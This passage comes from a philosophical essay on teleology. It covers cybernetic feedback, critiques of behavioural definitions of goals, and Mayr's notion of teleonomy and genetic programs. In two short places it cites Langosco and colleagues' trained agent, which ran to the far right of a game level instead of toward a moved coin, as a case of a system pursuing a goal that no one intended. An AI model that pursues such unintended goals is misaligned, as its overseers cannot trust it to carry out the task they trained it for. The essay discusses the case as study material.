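When *k* is 0.5, the thermostat halves the error each time and the room warms steadily toward 20. When *k* is 1.5, it overshoots at every step, but by less each time, so the room still settles at 20. When *k* is 2.5, every correction is in the right direction but so large that it leaves the room further from 20 than before. The error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2, and it shrinks without overshooting only if *k* is no more than 1. MIT's notes derive the same rule for a crane that moves along a track to a set position. *Analyzing System Behavior* (Hartz, 2019) finds the same three patterns in a robot approaching a wall.

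Each correction depends only on the present temperature and the setting on the dial, so the loop involves no backward causation. The room does not have to reach 20 degrees. When *k* is 2.5, the temperature never settles there, yet its distance from 20 still controls what the thermostat does. A system can therefore be teleological in the 1943 sense and fail to reach its goal, just as a physician in Aquinas's example can fail to heal a patient.

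A system can also settle somewhere other than its goal. Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and the room loses one degree at every step to the cold air outside. The temperature rises to 18 and stays there, because the thermostat then adds half of the remaining two degrees, replacing the degree lost. (A steady wind likewise keeps MIT's crane slightly out of position.) From the temperatures alone, we could not distinguish this room from a perfectly insulated one with its thermostat set to 18. We would also have to measure the heat loss or look at the dial. We therefore cannot always infer a process's goal from where it comes to rest, even if it returns there after every disturbance.

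### Overshooting in machines and patients

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that behaves much like the thermostat with *k* at 2.5. It is designed to hit a moving light, which controls its path. If the machine swings too far to one side, the light turns it back with an even stronger stimulus. If it then overshoots again, its swings keep growing and it misses the light.

They were struck by how closely this resembles the effects of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. A patient with this damage has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. According to Wiener, the engineering led them to the patients. He and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any disorder made a person reaching for something overshoot and oscillate uncontrollably. Rosenblueth immediately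 told them about purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum.

Wiener also describes a patient in whom syphilis has damaged the part of the spinal cord that receives sensations from the legs. The patient has to watch his feet as he walks, and he cannot stand blindfolded. Wiener attributes this to defective feedback, and purpose tremor to excessive feedback.

Based on the analogy, the 1943 paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. This was a good guess, but delay can cause the swings as well as corrections that are too strong. With *k* = 1, the room should reach 20 degrees in one step, but suppose the thermostat always acts on the temperature from one step earlier. If the room has been at 10 for some time, its temperature goes to 20, 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10, and repeats this cycle forever. When the room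 first reaches 20, the thermostat is still responding to the old reading of 10, so it adds another ten degrees. Reducing *k* to 0.5 makes the swings die away. Hartz shows that, in general, the longer the delay in a loop, the harder it is to keep the loop stable.

The patients' problem seems closer to delay. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve*, asked 11 patients and 11 healthy people of similar ages to follow an unpredictably moving dot by bending their elbows. The patients corrected their errors as strongly as the healthy people but lagged further behind the dot. The researchers could account for the difference with a model in which healthy people predict the results of their own movements before the delayed signals arrive, and the patients do not.

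*Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in virtual reality. The 17 patients with ataxia took 144 milliseconds to respond to an error, compared with 123 for 18 people without it. The patients' corrections were also about 25% weaker. When the researchers simulated the patients with corrections of normal strength, tracking became slightly worse, so the weaker corrections may be a way of coping with the delay.

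If "excessive feedback" means corrections that are too strong, Wiener's diagnosis does not fit these patients. The 1943 wording has held up better. It attributes the swings to poorly damped feedback that becomes positive instead of negative at certain frequencies, which can happen when signals arrive late.

### Prediction

The scheme's last division is between predictive and non-predictive teleological behaviour. An amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, and Wiener and Bigelow wanted their anti-aircraft device to calculate the future position of its target in the same sense. The cat is guided by its present estimate of that place, which the mouse may never reach. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction because the cat predicts only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must also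 predict the stone's path, which makes the prediction second-order. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

How well an animal can predict depends partly on its senses and partly on its nervous system. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow think a bloodhound follows a trail without predicting anything because smell tells it only about distance, while sight and hearing locate things more accurately. They also think a rat or a dog probably cannot manage predictions of the third or fourth order, and they suggest that this limit may be one of the things that separate humans from other mammals. Aquinas distinguished animals, which apprehend their ends, from plants and stones, which do not. The 1943 scheme does not make this distinction and separates ways of reaching a goal only by how complicated they are.

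If a wood thrush compares its heading with some fixed direction and corrects its course when the wind pushes it off, its flight is teleological by the 1943 definition. Feedback would explain how the bird stays on course, which Aquinas's account of its form left open, but not why it flies south or why it sets out at all. Mayr later argued that feedback only helps to carry out a program the bird already has.

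### The disclaimer about final causes

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow make fairly modest claims for their classification of behavior. They say that each division picks out one feature that happens to interest them and lumps everything else together, and that many other schemes are possible. They like theirs because it applies equally well to machines and living things.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledge that machines and living things differ inside. Organisms contain a lot of protein, while machines are mostly metal. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at the same time, whereas a television works more like an eye with a single cone that takes in about 20 million points a second, one after another. They remark that the best model of a cat is another cat. Nahas therefore takes them to be comparing relations. On this reading, a torpedo is related to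 its target as a cat is to a mouse, whatever the torpedo and the cat are made of.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow say very little about final causes. They write that discussing causality, determinism and final causes is beyond the scope of their essay, and that purposefulness, as they define it, is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They see no conflict between teleology and determinism. A torpedo that corrects its course and a shell that cannot may both follow deterministic laws, though only the torpedo is teleological. They add that causality is a one-way "functional relationship", whereas teleology is concerned with behaviour.

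Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's claim that purpose has nothing to do with causality is odd, and Nahas considers several things they could have meant. They may have been contrasting ordinary one-way causation with the circular causation in a feedback loop, where the temperature affects the heating and the heating affects the temperature. But they make the claim about all purposeful behaviour, including the snake's strike, which no feedback loop guides. Or they may have thought, as some biologists later did, that talk of purposes describes behaviour without explaining it.

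On the interpretation Nahas finds most likely, we discover causes by studying how an object works (the functional method) and purposes by studying what it does in its surroundings (the behaviouristic method). On this reading, anyone who worries that a goal might be a cause acting from the future has confused the two methods.

This makes good sense of their remark about "functional" relationships, but their behaviouristic method still relies on causes. They define input as outside events that *modify* the object, and feedback as signals that modify and guide what it does, and both definitions are causal. We could perhaps classify a movement as purposeful without mentioning causes, but not as teleological, because a teleological movement is controlled by the remaining error.

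All the causes in such a loop are efficient causes. The low temperature and the dial setting make the thermostat turn on the heater, and the heater warms the room. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately did not address whether the heater also runs *for the sake of* a warm room, in a way that helps to explain why it runs. Someone who wants to use their work against Aquinas would need to argue separately that a complete description of the loop leaves nothing for a final cause to explain.

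## Counterexamples to the feedback definition and attempts to repair it

That argument would also need a definition that correctly identifies teleological behaviour. Critics soon described cases that the 1943 definition seems to get wrong, and philosophers spent about thirty years trying to repair it.

### Taylor's roulette wheel and clock

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to much of the paper's vocabulary. He noted, for example, that a motionless object behaves, in the paper's sense, as long as other things move around it, because its relation to them changes.

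Taylor's more serious objection concerned purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had defined a goal as a final condition correlated with some other object or event, and had given roulette wheels and clocks as examples of machines without purposes. Taylor changed both examples slightly. If someone weights the wheel, it tends to stop at one number. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day, its hands reach a final condition that coincides exactly with an event. Both machines now seem to fit the definition, though nobody would say the clock had been aiming at the new year.

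Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year that a purpose must be recognisable from the act itself, without studying the inside of the object. This answers the clock counterexample fairly well, because nothing the clock did before midnight tended toward stopping then, and a repaired clock would probably run past the next midnight. The weighted wheel does show a tendency, and Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted it as purposeful, along with the compass needle.

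They also asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man "with the clear purpose of running him down", in a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. Whether a driver or a mechanism steers the car may make no important difference to the analysis if the purpose really is clear. But a driver who only wants to frighten the man, and means to brake at the last moment, drives the same way until then.

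Taylor was not satisfied, because he thought nobody could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. He also pointed out that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to know what they are trying to do. On his account, purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some result and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. He used "belief" broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him had, in Taylor's sense, believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor also observed that in 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had defended almost the same view as the cyberneticians, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. According to Nahas, Wiener had known Perry at Harvard.

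Taylor's account excludes both the clock and the wheel, since neither wants anything, but it also excludes much that biologists hoped to count as purposeful. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel later objected to a similar theory on the grounds that nothing inside a tadpole resembles a desire to become a frog. Taylor could accept this and say that tadpoles have no purposes. He and the cyberneticians would then disagree more about how widely to use the word "purpose" than about tadpoles.

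### The empty mouse hole

In 1959 Israel Scheffler, another American philosopher, raised a different objection. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mouse hole, but the mouse has gone. The 1943 paper required signals from the goal, and an absent mouse sends none. There is also no distance between cat and mouse that could control what the cat does. Yet we would still say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse. Okasha gives the similar case of a salmon that swims back toward the stream where it hatched, although the stream has dried up.

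A defender might say that the cat's real goal is something that does exist, such as a place near the hole. But the cat would leave that place at once if a mouse ran across the room. It seems better to say that the cat *would* catch a mouse if one came out. Yet the cat would also drink a bowl of cream if someone put one down, and it does not follow that it is waiting at the hole for cream. So we can't tell from what the cat would do in other circumstances which of these possible results explains why it is crouching at the hole and not in the kitchen.

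The cream is an instance of Scheffler's other difficulty, that the same behaviour can fit several goals. Experiments sometimes help. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Their movements keep the light around them fairly constant, and with it, Wright believed, their oxygen supply. By shining artificial lights on the water, a biologist can separate the two and show that the plankton follow the light. Wright concluded that constant light is their goal, while the function of the behaviour is to secure oxygen. (Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators.)

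An experiment like this works less well when one result leads to the other than when the two merely accompany each other. For example, a cat catches a mouse, eats it and stops being hungry, and we could call any of these results its goal. Okasha suggests that choosing one result in such a sequence as the goal is probably partly a matter of convention.

### Persistence and plasticity

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and Nagel, in books and articles from 1961 to 1977, looked for a definition that did not depend on signals from the goal. They relied on two features of behaviour, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it returns to its course toward the goal after a disturbance, and plastic if it can reach the goal from many starting points or by different routes.

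In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) contrast a thrown ball with a bacterium swimming toward food. When a gust deflects the ball, it does not return to its original path. The bacterium constantly strays from a straight line, but on average it keeps moving toward the higher concentration of food, and it can start anywhere in the region where the concentration varies. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts a more striking example of plasticity from Sommerhoff. Once a rat has learned its way through a maze to a box of food, an experimenter can flood the maze and the rat will swim to the box. Its movements differ from the ones it practised, so a record of its muscle contractions would not show what the two journeys have in common.

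Nagel's main example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster. If it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes such cases using deflecting forces, which move a system away from its goal state, and restoring forces, which move it back. The system is persistent if, within limits, the restoring forces eventually balance the deflecting forces, and plastic if the restoring forces can act from various directions and with various strengths.

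This behavioural definition applies whether or not the system contains a feedback loop, so it can cover systems whose workings nobody yet understands. It fits people less well than one might expect. As Okasha remarks, people often drop a goal at the first setback, or forget it and do something else, but they were still pursuing it until then.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl passes both tests. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if someone flicks it away, but hardly anyone thinks it is trying to reach the bottom.

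The marble's distances from the centre can even match the thermostat's errors. If the bowl is full of thick syrup, the marble creeps toward the bottom without rolling past it. Near the bottom of a round bowl, the force pulling the marble back is proportional to its distance from the centre, and in thick syrup its speed is too. If it starts 10 centimetres away and covers half of the remaining distance every second, it will be 5 centimetres away after one second, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three. The thermostat's errors, in degrees, were the same with *k* at 0.5, so someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which system had produced them.

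In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues could have excluded the marble by pointing out that gravity supplies the energy for its movement. Rosenblueth and Wiener could no longer give that reply once they had accepted the compass needle, which swings back to north after a push much as the marble rolls back to the bottom.

One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel saw that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would then have one too, so calling something goal-directed would distinguish it from very little. Another response is to say that a system has a goal only if somebody cares where it ends up. Bedau objects that there are surely undiscovered living things whose goals interest no one, and that caring very much about a marble does not give it a goal.

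### Nagel's independent variables

Following Sommerhoff, Nagel added the condition that the variables controlling a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur together with any value of the others. The marble in the bowl fails this condition because its position fixes the force that pulls it back. In a heated room, by contrast, no law of nature prevents the air from being cold while the heater is off. The heater's state depends on the air temperature only because someone has connected them through a thermostat.

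The condition seems to identify a real difference, but it is hard to state correctly. In a working thermostat, the room cannot stay cold with the heater off, so the variables are not independent. The condition therefore excludes working systems, which it was meant to include. Nagel revised it in 1977 to set aside any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was Watt's governor, in which two weights on hinged arms spin with a steam engine, swing outward as it speeds up and partly close the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

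Bedau replies that if the bowl is broken and loses its sides, the marble no longer returns to the centre, so the balance of forces in the original system also depended on how someone had arranged its parts. The bowl seems to play the same role for the marble as the governor does for the engine.

Nagel could reply that when someone disconnects the governor, the engine's speed and the spread of the arms can each vary without the other, whereas when someone breaks the bowl, the restoring force disappears. This is a fair reply to Bedau's example, but it doesn't work for two tanks of water connected by a pipe near the bottom. While the pipe is closed, each tank can have any level. Once it is open, the levels become equal from any starting point, and they become equal again if someone pours a bucketful into one tank. The levels are independent in Nagel's sense, and only the pipe links them, but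 equal levels are no more a goal of the tanks than the bottom of the bowl is a goal of the marble.

Requiring the system to be more complicated does not repair the definition either. Bedau considers a requirement that at least two independent variables govern the system, but a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature meets it. If the requirement is instead two independent *restoring* forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the system that regulates water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles respond separately to the blood and not to each other. Finally, one might require a long and indirect causal connection between the disturbance and the correction. Bedau imagines a pair of linked pendulums whose rubber bands change temperature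 with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These pendulums meet the requirement but still have no goal.

### Direction from an outer field

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally. They keep persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness but do not define it by them. On their view, goal-directedness depends on a larger physical structure that surrounds the thing and directs it wherever it is. They call any such structure a field. Examples include the Earth's magnetic field, which guides sea turtles to the beach where they hatched, a chemical gradient in an embryo, and the solid sides of a lake, which return rainwater to it.

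One of Babcock and McShea's examples is a dung beetle that rolls a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. Experimenters found that beetles that could see the Milky Way went in straight lines, while those wearing small shields that blocked their view of the sky became disoriented. A description of the beetle's nerves and muscles would leave out the Milky Way, which it steers by. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023), Babcock and McShea make the same point about a bacterium, which needs the right machinery to detect food and swim but has nothing inside it that indicates where the food is.

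This explains persistence and plasticity fairly well. A field covers a wide area, so it can correct a bacterium that has drifted and guide one that starts somewhere new. It also helps explain the cat at the empty mouse hole, since the smell of a mouse can keep a cat there after the mouse has gone. Critics object that the theory is too broad. Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a field is no more permissive than that of a mechanism, which scientists use without complaint. They also count gravity as a field that directs smaller bodies toward the centre of a larger one. On this view a falling stone has an end again, but the source of that end is outside the stone rather than in its form, as Aquinas thought.

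A more serious problem is that a field does not determine which goal a thing has. Turtles from different beaches swim through the same magnetic field, yet each returns to its own beach. A turtle can use the field to locate itself, but something in the turtle must make one beach its destination. A thrush flies south in autumn and north in spring, though the Earth's magnetic field does not reverse in between. A thermostat's target temperature is also set by its dial rather than by the air in the room.

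Babcock and McShea can answer that a field only has to be outside the thing it directs. Hormones circulating through an animal form a field around its organs, and a change in them might make a thrush reverse direction in spring. In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), they distinguish goal-directedness from self-directedness and say that an agent has more agency the more layers of such fields it contains. This is plausible, but it means that what makes south the bird's goal in autumn is inside the bird after all.

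### What the tests can settle

Even without a satisfactory definition, persistence and plasticity are real features of behaviour, and anyone can test for them by disturbing a system or starting it somewhere else. For example, someone could catch a young thrush on its way south and release it several hundred kilometres to the west. If it turned southeast, toward its usual destination, that would suggest it was making for a particular place, whereas carrying on due south would suggest it was only keeping to a heading. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they moved the coin. Their agent's behaviour proved persistent with respect to the far right of the level but generally not with respect to the coin. Later researchers have developed more formal behavioural measures of this kind for AI systems.

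The tests also require us to specify the supposed goal. A stone dropped from a tower on a windy day reaches the ground from any height and wherever the wind blows it, but the wind can easily make it miss a particular paving stone. The dropped stone passes both tests if the goal is the ground, but fails if the goal is that paving stone.

Persistence and plasticity do not explain why a system should have the goal it has. Suppose that an animal's kidneys are diseased and reliably hold its blood at a harmful concentration. As Bedau points out, a faulty system like this is persistent and plastic with respect to the wrong state, so on Nagel's definition the harmful state is its goal. A physician would say that the kidneys are failing to do what they should. To justify that judgement, we need something besides the animal's present behaviour, such as its nature, its program or the history of its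 species.

Bedau thinks the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ that contains a marble-like object in a bowl. The object rolls as any marble would, but now its rolling helps the creature, and it belongs to a system with a goal. He concludes that a system's internal causes alone cannot determine whether it is goal-directed. The example supports this less clearly than he suggests, because balance is a goal of the whole creature and the organ has the *function* of helping with it. The object may therefore have gained a function rather than a goal.

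Bedau's proposal is nonetheless close to Aquinas's claim that every end is a good, and it raises the question of whose good is involved. A warm room benefits the tenants, not the thermostat. Water is good for a plant, because the plant can be better or worse off. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests. The philosopher Hans Jonas likewise looked for purpose in an organism's need to keep itself alive.

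The agent in the coin game is a harder case for Bedau. Running to the far right when the coin is elsewhere does not help its trainers, and it is hard to see how it helps the network. Bedau allows that a system can have a goal that is not really valuable if a suitable person believed or intended it to be valuable. But nobody intended the agent to run to the far right. So Bedau must either deny that the agent was pursuing the far right or accept that a system can pursue something that has no value to anyone and that no one intended it to pursue.

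## Teleonomy: goal-directedness owed to a program

If a system can have a goal that nobody values and nobody intended, something about the system itself must make it that system's goal. Philosophers who tried to repair the feedback definition mostly looked for that something in behaviour. Biologists started by looking for a better word, and later came to look for it inside the organism.

### Pittendrigh's word

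In a 1958 chapter on adaptation, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic". Biologists could see that turtles come ashore to lay their eggs, but many felt it was unscientific to say so. Pittendrigh wanted the new word to emphasise that describing something as end-directed "does not carry a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle" (quoted in Hennig 2011, *Teleonomy*). A biologist could then say that a turtle comes ashore to lay her eggs without implying that the eggs, which she has not yet laid, cause her to do so.

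Aristotle did not claim that ends act backwards in time. He listed the end and the efficient cause separately, so shelter is the end of a house and the builder is its efficient cause. Hennig finds nothing in Aristotle to suggest backward causation or that ends have to be in a mind, and thinks his biology is itself teleonomic in Pittendrigh's sense. The claim about teleonomy goes a little too far, because Pittendrigh wanted only to describe end-directedness, whereas Aristotle thought that an animal's need for sharp front teeth helps to explain why they grow sharp.

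Still, Pittendrigh had a good reason for separating description from explanation. People had to notice that animals are adapted before Darwin could explain it, and if his explanation had failed, the adaptation would still have been there. The psychologist Floyd Allport had used "teleonomic" similarly in 1937. He objected to explaining a man's kind acts by a trait of kindness, and preferred to describe what the man habitually tries to do. Nahas finds no evidence that Pittendrigh knew of Allport's usage, but Pittendrigh told Mayr in a letter that the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had strongly influenced him.

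Pittendrigh said much less about what makes a system end-directed. He held that nothing can be organised without being organised for some end, so an army, or even a room, is as end-directed as a bird. Other biologists soon used "teleonomy" differently. George Williams applied it to the study of adaptation, and Jacques Monod to the way living things are set up to preserve and multiply their species, but Mayr wanted a narrower meaning.

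### Five things called teleological

Mayr complained that philosophers kept looking for a single account of teleology when people had used the word for several different things. In 1992 he distinguished four of them. Five years later, in the interview *Changing ideologies*, he added purposive behaviour. He said he had ignored it in his earlier papers because it bothered him and he had thought it strictly human.

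| Kind | Mayr's example | Where the end comes from, according to Mayr |
|---|---|---|
| Teleomatic process | A dropped stone comes to rest, or red-hot iron cools to room temperature | Natural laws alone, which give it an endpoint but no goal |
| Teleonomic process | A bird migrates | A program in the organism |
| Purposive behaviour | Lions split into two groups to surround their prey | Planning by an intelligent animal |
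| Adapted feature | The heart or the eye | Past natural selection, though the feature is not heading toward anything |
| Cosmic teleology | A drive in nature toward perfection | Nowhere, because there is no such drive |

A teleomatic process stops when it has used up some potential, as the cooling iron does, or when it meets an obstacle, as the stone does. Mayr thinks it makes no sense to ask what such a process is for, any more than to ask for what purpose lightning struck a particular tree. The question does make sense for adapted features. William Harvey said he came to think that the blood circulates by wondering why the veins have valves. But Mayr would not call an adapted feature such as the heart teleological, because it is not progressing toward an endpoint.

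He also denied that evolution has a goal. Natural selection starts over in every generation with whatever variants have survived, and biologists can tell only afterwards whether a change was an improvement.

The line between teleonomic and purposive behaviour is less clear. In a 1961 essay quoted at length in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993), Mayr wrote that a migrating bird and an insect choosing a host plant both act purposefully because they have been programmed to. He called this "a purely mechanistic purposiveness". The lions presumably plan with nervous systems that also developed under genetic instructions, and Mayr never explained in any detail why their hunt should need a separate category.

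### What a program is

In the 1961 essay, Mayr reserved "teleonomic" for systems that work on the basis of a program, or code of information. In 1974 he applied the term to processes and behaviour instead, defining a teleonomic process or behaviour as "one which owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Nahas explains the change with one of Mayr's examples, a torpedo. It can seek a target once fired, but in storage it pursues nothing, however well its parts fit together.

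Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it. He held that a program is material and exists before the process starts.

A closed program has all its instructions in the DNA, and Mayr thought that most insect instincts work this way. An open program has gaps that experience fills. A newly hatched gosling, for instance, has a program for following a parent, but it learns which animal to follow from what it sees early in life. Mayr also recognised somatic programs, which are in the body and not in the genes. When a male turkey displays to a hen, a program in his nervous system directly controls his movements. His nervous system developed under genetic instructions but now works independently of them.

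The definition of teleonomy does not depend on where a program came from. A process would be just as teleonomic whether its program arose through a single lucky mutation, through learning or, as Mayr believed of genetic programs, through natural selection.

Mayr credited the cyberneticians with seeing that goal-directed behaviour is active and corrects its errors, but he thought they had emphasised the wrong thing. Feedback makes the pursuit of a goal more precise, but it does not start the pursuit or set the goal. A person sets the thermostat's temperature, and a naval officer chooses which ship the torpedo is fired at. In the worked thermostat example, the value of *k* determined whether and how the room approached 20 degrees, but the arithmetic did not determine that the target was 20 rather than 15.

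Mayr was right about this, but he went too far in saying that feedback is of minor consequence. A thrush with a perfect program and no means of correcting for wind would often end up in the sea. Also, in both of his examples the goal comes from a person. Mayr needed the program to set the bird's goal, as the officer sets the torpedo's.

### Escaping the winter

Mayr writes that the wood thrush migrates "in order to escape the winter". Philosophers who wanted to avoid this wording could say instead that the bird migrates to warmer climates and thereby escapes the winter. This uncontroversial statement describes a journey and one of its effects.

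But the journey also burns a good deal of the thrush's fat and carries its parasites south. "Thereby" applies to these effects as well as to the escape, whereas "in order to" identifies the escape as the effect that helps to explain the journey. Replacing "in order to" with "thereby" also fails when the bird doesn't arrive. A thrush that drowns in the Gulf of Mexico has not reached a warmer climate and thereby escaped the winter, yet it set out for the same reason as the thrushes that arrived.

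Mayr thought that physicists can manage with "what?" and "how?", but that since Darwin no explanation in biology has been complete until someone has also asked "why?". He cared most about this last question, and the replacement discourages it because a biologist can write that the bird flew south and escaped the winter without asking why it flew south.

On Mayr's account, the original sentence is true partly because of a program that the thrush has carried since before it hatched. In autumn the program starts the flight and keeps it going until the bird reaches a certain region. Mayr lists reaching a geographical position among the endpoints that a program can contain.

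However, such a program need not contain anything about winter. It might be little more than an instruction to fly in a certain direction for some weeks once the days grow short. The program would then support the claim that the thrush flies in order to get to Central America, or perhaps only in order to keep to a heading. Escaping winter would instead explain why thrushes with this program left more descendants than thrushes without it. Wright's plankton are similar, since they follow the light and gain something else by doing so.

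Nahas explains that Mayr divided biology into the study of immediate causes, which answers "how" questions, and the study of evolution, which answers "why" questions. Mayr assigned teleonomy to the first. The phrase "in order to escape the winter" therefore combines a claim about this bird with a claim about its ancestors, and the program accounts only for the claim about this bird.

### The goal before the journey

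Neither claim involves backward causation, because the ancestors lived long ago and the program was already in the egg. Mayr insisted that the goal of a teleonomic activity does not lie in the future, because the program already contains it. The thrush that drowned had the same program as the others, so its flight has the same explanation even though the bird never arrived.

The program plays the same role in explaining the bird's behaviour as an intention does for a man who walks for his health, or a natural tendency for Aquinas's grain of wheat. Its advantage over the tendency is that it is material, so a biologist could in principle find it, alter it and see whether the bird flies somewhere else. But Mayr admitted that biologists usually infer the program from the behaviour. Until someone finds it, the claim that a thrush flies south because of a migration program means little more than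 that something inside the thrush makes it fly south.

Pittendrigh coined "teleonomic" to avoid treating ends as efficient causes, but Mayr avoided backward causation by placing the end in a program that is itself an efficient cause, since it starts and steers the flight. Averroes had similarly treated the bath in a man's mind as an efficient cause. Vitale (2021), in *The Teleological Program*, cites the Aristotle scholar Quarantotto's objection that reading Aristotle's end as a program reduces the final cause to a moving cause.

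### Aristotle's form and the unmoved mover

Mayr claimed that Aristotle's *eidos*, or form, had many of the properties that biologists now ascribe to the genetic program, and that only the discovery of DNA turned this sound intuition into a scientific concept. The comparison has some merit, because a thrush's form, like its genetic program, is supposed to be at work from the beginning of its development, to guide its growth toward an adult of the right kind, and to come from its parents.

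Mayr took the comparison with Aristotle from two molecular biologists, François Jacob and Max Delbrück. In 1971 Delbrück wrote that Aristotle's phrase "unmoved mover" perfectly describes DNA, because "it acts, creates form and development, and is not changed in the process". He suggested that Aristotle developed the idea in his biological studies and only later applied it to physics and the heavens. Mayr, in turn, called teleonomic programs unmoved movers.

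The comparison of DNA to Aristotle's unmoved mover describes DNA well, since a cell can use the same gene to make a protein thousands of times without changing the gene's sequence. It is less accurate about Aristotle. His unmoved mover moves the heavens by being an object of desire, which makes it a final cause, while a molecule that sets off chemical reactions is an efficient cause.

The comparison with form has a similar weakness, because DNA is one of the materials of a thrush, whereas the form of a house is not one of its materials. The order of the units in the DNA is a better candidate for the form, but an order is not material in the way Mayr's first mark seems to require. A Thomist would add that a form belongs to the whole animal.

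### Uranium, falling stones and loaded dice

Ernest Nagel doubted whether Mayr could separate teleonomic from teleomatic processes. The decay of uranium has a predictable outcome, he argued, so one could also say that uranium is programmed to decay. Eve-Marie Engels, who wrote a German study of teleology, made the same point about a stone, which predictably falls when released.

Mayr replied that predictability does not make something a program. He wrote that if a stone fell in the mountains and killed someone, Engels would have to say that the stone was programmed to kill. But she could say instead that the stone was programmed to reach the ground and that the death was an accident, just as it is an accident when a thrush programmed to fly south hits a window.

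Mayr's better reply was that every lump of uranium decays according to the same laws, while programs are highly specific and often unique. Rearranging the units in a stretch of DNA can change what the organism grows into without changing the laws of chemistry, whereas a lump of uranium contains no instructions to rearrange.

Mayr's own examples sometimes undermined this reply. In a 1974 passage that Vitale quotes, he wrote that the simplest program is perhaps the weight inside a loaded die or on a "fixed" number wheel. The number wheel is almost the same as Taylor's weighted roulette wheel, which had caused trouble for Rosenblueth and Wiener. If a weight can be a program, so can the shape of a bowl, which would make the marble teleonomic.

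By 1992 Mayr had changed his mind and held that artefacts are only analogous to teleonomic things. Vitale finds this paradoxical, because Mayr took the concept of a program from computers, which are artefacts, and in the same essay called the two kinds of program strictly equivalent. Mayr could have excluded the die without excluding computers, because cells have machinery that reads DNA and computers have machinery that reads programs, but a die has no machinery that reads its weight.

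Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, argues that Mayr's other ways of distinguishing teleomatic from teleonomic processes also fail. Mayr said that teleomatic processes happen automatically, but he also described teleonomic ones as strictly causal and mechanistic, which makes them automatic too. He said that teleomatic processes end when they have used up some potential, but so does an athlete's race if she runs it as fast as she can. These objections seem right, and they leave the program as the only basis for the distinction.

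### Whether genes run themselves

For Mayr's purposes, a program has to start and control the process as well as store information. Jacob and Monod had described the genome in 1961 as containing both the blueprints for proteins and the means of controlling their production. Nahas points out that biologists already had another option. At a 1956 meeting, David Nanney had contrasted the idea of DNA as a "master molecule" that runs the cell with the idea that the whole cell uses its DNA as a resource.

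According to Nahas, the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller objected that the idea of a genetic program gives genes two incompatible roles, as both the switches and the things switched on and off. If a bird's goals come from its genome, the genome must be able to activate and regulate itself.

A defender of the program can answer that this is not a contradiction, because one gene can produce a protein that switches on a second gene, whose own protein switches off the first. But this answer means giving up the unmoved mover, since every part of such a loop is moved by another part, and control belongs to the network as a whole.

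Evidence about development also counts against a program that runs itself. Vitale describes research on methylation, in which small chemical groups attach to DNA and help to silence genes or leave them active. Signals from the material around the cell's nucleus, from other cells in the early embryo and from the outside environment can determine which genes are active, so two cells with the same DNA can develop quite differently. Jacob himself had treated the program cautiously, as a model borrowed from computers, and had noted differences between genetic and computer programs. For example, a computer can add to its program or delete from it according to its results, whereas experience does not rewrite the DNA sequence.

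Mayr could reply that he had never confined programs to DNA. He wrote that each stage of an embryo's development is, so to speak, a somatic program for the next stage, and he suggested that adapted features such as organs might also count as somatic programs. Signals from neighbouring cells then become part of the program and no longer interfere with it. But the program now includes most of the organism. Saying that a thrush develops and migrates because of its program comes close to saying that it does so because of how it is organised. That may be true, and it may even be closer to what Aristotle meant by form, but one can no longer distinguish the program from the rest of the bird.

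### A type of result

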